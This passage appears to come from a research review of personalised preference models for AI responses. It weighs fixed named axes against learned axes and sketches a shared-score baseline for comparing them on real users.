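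A more likely explanation is that a survey answer is easier to interpret. Someone who agrees that religion is important in their life has stated an opinion on one subject, and that opinion helps to predict others. Two AI responses can differ in length, tone, accuracy and many other ways, so a choice between them is only weak evidence of what the person cares about. More choices should gradually strengthen that evidence, and Ryan and colleagues found that each extra choice raised their judge's accuracy on Chatbot Arena by about 0.8 points.

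People may also disagree less about AI responses than about religion or immigration, since most users want correct, clear answers. The choice of test pairs also affects the results, because simulated datasets often exclude pairs on which the users agree.

In some studies, personalised models predict people's real choices between AI responses slightly better than a shared model does. Lee and colleagues' method beat a shared model by 1.7 points on PRISM, although the two models also differed in design. Eldagla and colleagues found no gain in their tests. These results could both be right if individual tastes have a small effect that only some methods can detect.

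### The missing comparison with fixed axes

None of these experiments compares a fixed-axis model with a learned one on the same real people. Ryan and colleagues describe Personalized Soups as limited to preset dimensions but do not include it in their benchmark. Dong and colleagues use the Personalized Soups data but do not test a model that has its three axes. Such a test would show little about how much the axes miss, because they describe the simulated users in that data completely.

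A useful comparison would start with one score shared by all users, then add personal weights on either a few named axes or the same number of learned ones. The shared score is necessary because named axes such as expertise, length and tone don't measure whether an answer is correct. Without it, the named axes could predict worse than the learned ones for reasons unrelated to personal taste.

Either named or learned axes could predict people better. If each named axis is a direction in the embedding space, a model with learned axes could in principle find the same directions, so it should do at least as well with unlimited data. With limited data, a well-chosen named axis has an advantage because the model doesn't have to discover it. Movva and colleagues' results hint at this. A personal weight on their single most divisive feature slightly improved predictions on Community Alignment, whereas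 Eldagla and colleagues' learned axes gave no measurable benefit from personalisation on the same dataset. However, the two studies used different samples and measures, and Movva and colleagues had already searched the data to find that feature.
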